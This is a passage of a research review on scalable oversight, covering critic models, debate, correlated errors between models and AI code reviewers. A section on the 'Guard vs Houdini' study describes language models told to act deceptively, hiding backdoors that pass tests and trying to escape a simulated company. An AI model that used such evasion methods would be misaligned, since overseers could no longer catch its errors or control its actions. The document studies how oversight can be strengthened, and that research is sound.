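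The lists did not help. People with them averaged 73%, and people without them 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The quality of the help may explain some of this, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, but the researchers had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

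More worryingly, after 20 minutes of checking GPT-4's answer, participants were on average more confident in it even when it was wrong. This happened even in the wave with the bonus. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their online research had some value.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a reader who confirms a few of them may start to trust the conclusion. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on questions where the available web pages are misleading too. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a large group that did the same searches without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

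A separate group of ten people searched the web without any AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would score exactly 75%, and the scores in the main experiment cluster closely around that number. The model's answers seem to have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the best.

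This suggests that the timing of a critique matters, because a list of things to check may not undo the impression a reviewer has already formed from a persuasive solution. A critique that states a specific error might work better than GPT-4's lists, which only told people where to look, but these experiments did not test that.

### Defects that pass the checks

Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that one of two answers was wrong, but people reviewing an AI agent's work often have no such hint. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three, along with an agent that wrote the code. In each round, one task had correct code, one had a bug that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but violated a requirement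 or failed in an unusual case. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The judges were again people, and the researchers knew the correct answers because they had planted the defects. There was no separate critic, although participants could ask the agent to check its own work.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them the results of their first three solutions. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterwards.

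Participants went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds, in just under 92% of tasks. The largest change was in how often they recognised the defect, which rose from 30.6% to 54.3%. The share of their checks that addressed the task's particular requirements also rose, from 50.0% to 62.9%, though this difference could be due to chance.

The feedback probably helped, but the study can't show how much. Nobody did both rounds without feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain. Participants also did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had failed might have been especially suspicious of the second task in the next round.

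In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the planted defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with cancelled charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the planted defect in 35. In five of those 35, they looked at the evidence but did not realise what it meant. In four more, they recognised the problem but failed to fix it.

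Dissanayake and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much a good critic could help. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks (74%) where they had revealing evidence, but in only 2 of the other 36. A critic that always pointed out the failing case would give everyone revealing evidence. The true benefit would probably be smaller than the gap suggests, because people who think of the right test are also likely to be better at understanding its result. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Still, finding the evidence, which a critic can do, seems to have been the larger obstacle.

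Participants' confidence was of little use for deciding which reviews to trust. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating, and those who caught the defect were only slightly more confident. The time they spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

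The rates shouldn't be taken as typical of code review. They ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, so a different choice of defects would have given very different averages. Dissanayake and colleagues also note that short exercises with planted defects do not capture the scale of real software projects.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Debate is another way to help a judge. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge picks the more convincing case. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model.

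Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate and consultancy in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), with both people and models as judges. The questions came from QuALITY and concerned stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The experimenters had the answer key. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. All their judges were models, and their verdicts were scored against known answers. The advantage of debate was weak or absent on tasks where the judge could see all the material.

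*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage also shrinks on QuALITY when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the original gain came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from better evaluation of arguments.

Hiding the text from the judge is therefore an imperfect substitute for a difference in ability. If the question is who stole the necklace, a debater can quote the sentence where the butler hides it, and a judge of ordinary intelligence then knows what the debater knows. With a hard program, the judge may already see every line but struggle to work out what the lines do together, and quoting them doesn't remove that difficulty.

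Hidden text is a better model of a reviewer who lacks time. An agent might produce far more files and logs than anyone will read, and a critic that finds the ten lines that matter would help its reviewer as the debaters helped Khan and colleagues' judges. This problem is real and growing, but solving it would provide less evidence about work that people would not understand even after reading all of it.

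The comparison with consultancy also needs care, because the baseline depends on which answer the consultant argues for. In Khan and colleagues' version, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. With model judges, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Debate helped when the model under review was wrong but hurt when the model was right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

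### Persuasion and accuracy

Khan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that persuasiveness helps judges when someone equally able argues the other side, and harms their accuracy when nobody does. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and because the consultants were wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell. In debate, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

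Measuring verdict accuracy matters more as models become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems had become more persuasive than human experts at persuasion. Such a result measures how far people move towards a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right. A critic that can correct a reviewer's mistaken opinion may be just as able to talk them out of a right one.

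The same worry applies to ratings of critiques. A study may report that people preferred the critiques or changed their minds after reading them, but it still needs an answer key to show that the critiques helped them reach the right verdict.

### When a weaker judge gains from a critic

Elasky and colleagues investigated when a critic makes a weaker judge more accurate, using models in every role. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also served as a critic in a separate role and stated whether it agreed and why. Unlike in the earlier debates, no model had to defend a position it would not have chosen. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem but not the answer key, which consisted of test cases for 976 competition programming problems and hidden solutions for the 120 visual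 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, approving all of them gives a judge 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because the F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

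The table compares debate with open consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge does its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
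| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, then 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, then 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Approving wrong solutions is the error that matters most if the verdicts are to serve as a training signal, because it rewards the flawed reasoning behind them.

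In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of testing it. Since these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

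Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts and did not improve accuracy. On code, a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone.

These are competition problems much like the ones on which McAleese and colleagues' critiques had failed to help two years earlier, but this time a single critique was enough to help. That fits their prediction about more capable critics. But the two experiments differ in more than their critics, because the judges in the newer one were models and assessed one solution at a time. Nobody has shown that the same critiques would help people.

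With a critic present, the successful judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own. Although they had checked the objections, they were about as accurate as if they had copied the critic's verdict. This is fine for a company that wants better labels, as long as the critic is honest, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because the judge, whether a person or a weaker model, is supposed to catch the cases where the critic is wrong.

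## Whether critics keep pace as systems grow stronger

Stronger models make better critics, but they also make mistakes that are harder to spot. So a critic's rising score on a fixed set of errors can't show whether oversight is getting easier. That depends on whether critics improve faster than mistakes become harder to spot.

### Models that criticise their own summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared the two trends in five OpenAI models of different strengths, all long obsolete. They fine-tuned each model to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the text is about a quiet king called Steve, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, because this is Steve from Minecraft.

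Each model learned to write summaries and critiques at the same time, so any knowledge it used for summarising should also have been available for critiquing. The models then critiqued their own summaries, and people judged whether the critiques were helpful.

Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found no fault in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. Even when people did find a fault, critics of any given strength had more trouble with summaries from stronger models. But the models' skill at critiquing grew faster than this difficulty, so stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than weaker models did.

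This study relied on people to identify flaws in summaries, and their judgments were imperfect. Without help, they found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries. That rose to 78% when Saunders and colleagues showed them up to eight of the model's critiques, so many of the summaries that had seemed flawless probably had flaws. The upward trend also appeared when the researchers counted every summary, including those without a known flaw, so it doesn't depend entirely on which flaws people noticed.

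People with help might also have accepted bad criticisms. To check this, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had deliberately included. Other people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The critiques helped people find more flaws with little loss of precision, but people still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

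In 2022, human critiques were substantially more helpful than those of the best model. In 2024, CriticGPT found more planted bugs than human contractors did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but model critics clearly improved a lot in absolute terms.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the scaling trend. They also tried four artificial tasks that a program could score, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order, and the results were similar but less clear. They had deliberately chosen tasks where a critique was easier to judge than an answer, so the results can't show what happens when the critique is hard to judge too. In one task, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions all held. The critic only had to name one condition that failed, which is quick to check.

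The researchers wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which they had not used on their models.

### What a model can write, recognise and explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad but not say why. Saunders and colleagues therefore distinguish three abilities of a model: writing answers (as a generator), estimating how likely an answer is to contain a flaw (as a discriminator), and describing a flaw in words that a person can check (as a critic).

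To put these abilities on one scale, they ask how well each would choose between two answers to the same question:

1. The generator's score is the average quality of an answer, with no choosing at all.
2. The discriminator's score is the quality of the answer that it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. For the critic's score, the model criticises both answers, and a person decides which critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are. The score is the quality of the answer that comes out better.

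Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers correctly 60% of the time. If the two answers are independent, a perfect chooser would end up with a correct one

$$1-0.4^2=84\%$$

of the time. If the discriminator's choices are correct 76% of the time and the critic's 70%, the model can recognise many of its own mistakes, but six percentage points of that benefit never reach the person who relies on its explanations.

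In the experiments, discriminators and critics both improved on the generator's average, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The discriminator did better than the critic on the summaries and the logic task, but worse on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. As models grew stronger, its lead on the summaries stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique.

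Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. A discriminator could learn to recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting what is wrong with any particular summary, and the model would then have no specific flaw to explain. On the other hand, the scoring favours the critic, because a person discards its false claims before they affect the choice.

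McAleese and colleagues tried the same comparison on code. They trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had planted a bug in a program. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They should have done very badly on these cases if the discriminator captured all of the model's knowledge.

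McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows. If discriminators miss some of that knowledge, the gap between what a model knows and what it explains could be larger than Saunders and colleagues measured. If the measured gap closes, that could also just mean that the discriminator is poor.

### Larger models or better training

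McAleese and colleagues also compared larger models with special training as ways to get a better critic. They trained critics from models of several sizes and counted how many planted bugs each one missed. Larger models missed fewer, and at a given size, a model with CriticGPT's special training missed far fewer than one with ordinary ChatGPT training. They estimate, using what they call a naive extrapolation, that matching the specially trained critic with a larger ordinary model would take about 30 times as much computing in pre-training, the initial and most general stage of training.

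The figure applies to planted bugs, the kind of error most of the critic's training data contained, so it probably overstates the critic's advantage on other errors. The result shows that developers can improve a critic cheaply without building a bigger model, but it can't show whether that critic would keep up with a code-writing model 30 times its size, because the bugs stayed the same while the critics grew.

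More recent models also differ in ways that size doesn't explain. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, object to an error in a task without being asked to. On average, they failed to object in about two thirds of cases. Scores differed by less than 10 points between sizes within a model family, but could differ by more than 30 between families. Size did help in one family, Qwen3-VL, where the score rose from 38.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version to 47.4 for the 235-billion-parameter one.

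This benchmark measures whether a model looks for errors unprompted as well as whether it can find them. A model that carries on with a flawed task might have found the error if asked for a critique. Still, both studies suggest that critics won't keep up just because models get larger, and that much depends on whether developers train models to criticize.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

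*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies more directly whether overseers keep pace with stronger systems. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, called Houdini. Language models play both roles in every combination, and each model gets one Elo score as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$. The difference between the two players' scores gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the same formula that McAleese and colleagues used to compare critiques. Engels and colleagues then relate these scores to general ability, measured by each model's Elo on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum ability, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when more ability no longer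 helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

On the rising part, a Guard of general ability $g$ has a score of $b_G+m_Gg$, and a Houdini that is stronger by $\Delta$ has a score of $b_H+m_H(g+\Delta)$. Houdini's lead is therefore

$$E_H-E_G=(b_H-b_G)+(m_H-m_G)\,g+m_H\Delta$$

If the Guard and Houdini improve together and $\Delta$ stays the same, the middle term determines whether oversight gets easier or harder. It gets easier if Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. If the Guard stays where it is while Houdini improves, $\Delta$ grows, and oversight gets harder unless Houdini gains nothing from the extra ability. People are closer to this second case. They will not become much more capable with each new model, so they need a critic that they can trust and that improves as the models do.

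Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games, then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first Guard. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead would mean people prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
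|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | Attackers improve quickly, Guards hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

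The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who picks a debater at random wins 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other three games. In all four games, the estimated success rate generally falls as the final system gets stronger.

The chain works much like recursive reward modelling. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Shorter steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more chances to fail. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides, and a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 300 points. If a single step covers a 400-point gap in general ability, Houdini leads by 100 points and the Guard wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard leads each contest by 100 points and wins it 64%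 of the time, so both steps succeed with probability $0.64^2$, or about 41%. With four steps of 100 points, the probability that all succeed falls to about 33%.

If the Guard had no such advantage over an equal opponent, one step would give 9% and two steps only 6%. So in this model, adding steps helps only where overseers already have an advantage. Critics would have that advantage only if checking work is easier than producing it.

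Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and calculated the success of whole chains from the fitted lines. They also told the Houdinis to act deceptively, which makes the test harsher than one on honest mistakes, but a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The direction of the trends is probably more informative than the percentages.

The code game also complicates the pessimistic reading. Stronger models did better as attackers because their backdoors were more likely to work, meaning that the program passed its ordinary tests but produced a wrong output on an input the attacker chose. Among working backdoors, the Guard missed those from stronger models no more often than those from weaker ones. But the backdoors were often obvious to people and sat in short programs, so the game doesn't show how well stronger attackers would hide something in a large software project.

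### More checks by the same model

Running a critic many times is another way to strengthen it without building a bigger model. McAleese and colleagues did not seriously test this on the competition problems where their critiques had failed to help people.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, provide some evidence on how much extra computing can help models check their own work. They first measure how much a good checker could help current systems. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 13.0 percentage points higher if it gets five attempts at each task and any success counts. For Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the difference is 20.9 points. A checker that always recognised the successful attempt would achieve the full gain.

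Buvanesh and colleagues tested how well two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, could pick out correct answers from their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem, scored each solution repeatedly and chose the one with the highest average score. Even with the best scoring method the researchers developed, the share of problems where the model chose a correct solution was, on average, 14.3 percentage points lower than the share where at least one of the 128 was correct.

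They then asked whether the remaining mistakes were random. Take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and let $p$ be the chance that the scoring fails to put the correct one ahead. Then

$$p=\underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the model's ranking varies from one round of scoring to the next, and bias and variance each contribute 0.25 to the error. If $p$ is 1, the model ranks the wrong solution higher every time, so the variance is zero and the whole error is bias. Averaging more scores makes the ranking more consistent, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time.

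As the two models used more computing to score answers, variance generally kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Larger models, which were not tested in this experiment, may have less bias. But for these two, the mistakes left after repeated checking were mostly ones the model makes consistently, and the natural remedy is to ask a different model.

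### Different models, similar mistakes

A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using the answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

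Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a bad sign for critics keeping pace, because a critic will overlook the errors it shares with the model it checks. As a made-up example, suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and its critic shares 30% of those errors. The critic will overlook errors in 6% of all answers. If a better model gets only 10% wrong but its better critic shares 60% of those errors, that critic will also overlook errors in 6% of all answers.

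Comparing errors fairly is tricky, since two very accurate models agree on most questions whether or not they have anything in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

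In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models, each right 90% of the time, would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% instead, their similarity is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

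They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Again, the more capable models made more similar errors. Little of this trend seems to come from capable models failing only on the hardest questions, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, both measures count this as a shared error. Such cases would make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors, because those models make fewer real ones. Neither study's main results separate out these cases, and it is hard to say how much they matter.

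Shared errors also affect models that act as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher grades to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge graded 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

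Kim and colleagues found a further problem when a judge compares other models' answers with its own. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. It also underrated more accurate models because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A critic that reads the reasoning behind an answer might avoid this. Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they measure whether models make the same mistakes when answering. This is only indirect evidence about whether critics overlook the same flaws in a long piece of work.

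### A second opinion from another family

Models' errors overlap, but not completely, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, show that the remaining differences can be useful. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing anything. At each token, the second model has assigned a probability $p_t$ to what the first one wrote. For an answer of $T$ tokens, its surprise is

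$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If it gave every token a probability of one half, the result is 2. If it gave every token 1%, the result is 100, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

Gorbett and Jana tested this on small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. On MMLU, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. The second model could catch mistakes that the first made with full confidence.

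On MMLU, it didn't seem to matter how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked. The best results came from pairs of similar size but different families, such as OLMo-7B with Qwen-7B as its checker, which scored 0.90. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on such tasks a different background can substitute for superior ability. But models of similar size can still differ in ability. In this pair, Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%.

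On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that aren't multiple choice, more capable checkers did help. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy scored 0.78 on average, while pairs with a small difference scored 0.59. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate on this task, the score was 0.42, worse than chance. A checker that lacks the same facts as the model it checks has no basis for detecting the error.

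A simpler check is to have the second model answer the question itself and see whether the answers match. On MMLU this worked about as well as measuring surprise. On school-level mathematics problems it worked far better, scoring 0.90 against 0.62. But the checker must be able to solve the problem, so these results are weak evidence about checking work that only the stronger system can do. Gorbett and Jana also did not test a checker less accurate than the model it checked, as overseeing a superhuman system would require.

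## AI reviewers in everyday use

The people in the experiments so far read critiques because researchers asked them to. A programmer with a deadline can ignore a critic or switch it off, so a critic that does well in experiments may still do little for oversight. Most of the evidence on everyday use comes from software development, where AI agents now write much of the code and other AI systems review it. These reviewers check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that colleagues can comment on before someone merges them.

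### A reviewer that programmers will tolerate

OpenAI trained such a reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that CriticGPT lacked the ability to use tools, a view of the whole project, and targets for speed and precision, all of which a working reviewer needs. Seeing the whole project matters because a code change can look fine by itself and still break something in another file.

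Most earlier automated reviewers gave the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how the change interacts with the rest of the codebase. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

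Better access raised both recall and precision, but OpenAI still gave up some recall for precision because developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. To decide whether a comment is worth making, OpenAI multiplies the chance that it is right by the loss it would prevent, then subtracts the effort of checking it and the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if the result is positive.

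To see how this works, measure everything in minutes of a programmer's time, with invented numbers. A comment takes 15 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 20, and the reviewer is 60% sure. If the bug would cost 300 minutes to repair later, the comment is worth

$$0.6\times300-15-0.4\times20=157$$

minutes. If the bug would cost only 20 minutes, the same sum gives $-11$, and the reviewer should keep quiet. With these costs, it should report the serious bug whenever it is more than about 11% sure, and the minor one only above about 88%.

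So the formula doesn't favour precision in every case. A reviewer looking for a disaster should put up with many false alarms, at least until people lose patience with its other comments. Trębacz and colleagues also want automated checks to favour sensitivity over precision during training, when no programmer has to read each objection. They warn that using one checker for both training and deployed review risks failure in both. The deployed reviewer's record is therefore only indirect evidence about whether critics would provide a good training signal.

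Some independent evidence supports having AI reviewers comment less. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) analysed 7,416 automated comments on 4,532 pull requests by AI agents. Where bots commented more, their comments were less relevant on average and the pull requests took longer to resolve. Difficult changes might cause both, so this doesn't prove that fewer comments would help.

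### What an accepted comment proves

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those that Codex cloud, the hosted version of the agent, had written entirely. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

An accepted comment shows that somebody responsible for the code thought it worth acting on. This is better evidence than a stranger's rating, but it doesn't prove there was a bug. Engineers may accept a doubtful comment because the change is harmless and Codex can make it for them, and they may reject a correct one. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour's work that it was right.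 She added that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

Acceptance rates are a rough guide to precision at best, and they leave out every error that drew no comment.

Developers outside OpenAI seem to accept much less of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The study used a stricter test than OpenAI's, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the committed code was closer to the suggestion than to the original and survived until the pull request was merged.

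Despite their low acceptance rate, AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted changes as people did. Developers adopted roughly 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions from AI and 14,500 of the 25,673 from people. Among suggestions for fixing defects, they adopted about 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. People may describe most defects in words instead of supplying replacement code, which would make their share look too small. Developers also had to reject or ignore some 73,000 AI suggestions.

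Many unadopted AI suggestions were still useful. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way. Those suggestions count as failures even though they led to a fix.

Anthropic reports a much lower error rate for its own AI reviewer. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true rate is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

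Another possible measure is whether a pull request gets merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) found that 45.2% of pull requests with only AI reviews were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with only human reviews. It recommends that AI reviewers supplement people rather than replace them. That may be good advice, but the comparison is weak support for it, because people may not bother to review a change they don't want, and because a good reviewer should also stop some changes from being merged.

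### Errors that the reviewer misses

Trębacz and colleagues measured a kind of recall. They collected problems in OpenAI's codebase that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then gave a newer reviewer different amounts of compute to find them again. Even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, it found a large share of the most serious problems. More compute mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. This fits the hope that checking work takes less compute than producing it.

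The reviewer always found more of the known problems in human-written code, though, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code as its budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may differ in how hard it is to check. They also caution that the test contains only issues people had already identified, so it can't score new findings without more human work. The test also leaves out whatever an earlier model missed, because the issues came from that model's comments.

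Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, which matters because related models tend to make the same mistakes. Similar pairings are common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. One product can run on several models, and people may have reviewed the changes too, so this doesn't mean a single model was the only check.

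OpenAI monitors whether its reviewer raises useful objections to Codex's code about as often as to human code. So far it does, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that oversight isn't weakening, though they admit they have no clean direct measure. The comparison could miss blind spots that the reviewer shares with Codex, because the reviewer wouldn't comment on the resulting errors and developers could go on accepting its other comments at the same rate.

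Errors that surface later are a better source of evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. These real errors had got past Anthropic's engineers, so they come closer than planted bugs to what oversight has to catch. However, Anthropic was testing its own reviewer and did not report how many false alarms it would have raised.

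### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI was already beginning to see people do this. A precise reviewer reports only the problems it is confident about, so a clean review doesn't mean there are none.

Over-reliance can cancel the whole benefit. Imagine that 10% of changes contain a serious bug and that people alone catch 60% of these, so bugs remain in 4% of changes. Now add an AI reviewer that catches half. If people then skim whatever it passes and catch only 10% of the remaining bugs, the share of changes with an undetected bug is

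$$10\%\times0.5\times0.9=4.5\%$$

which is slightly worse than before. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI's experience seems better. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes have needed later bug fixes, though they give no figures and have no comparison group.

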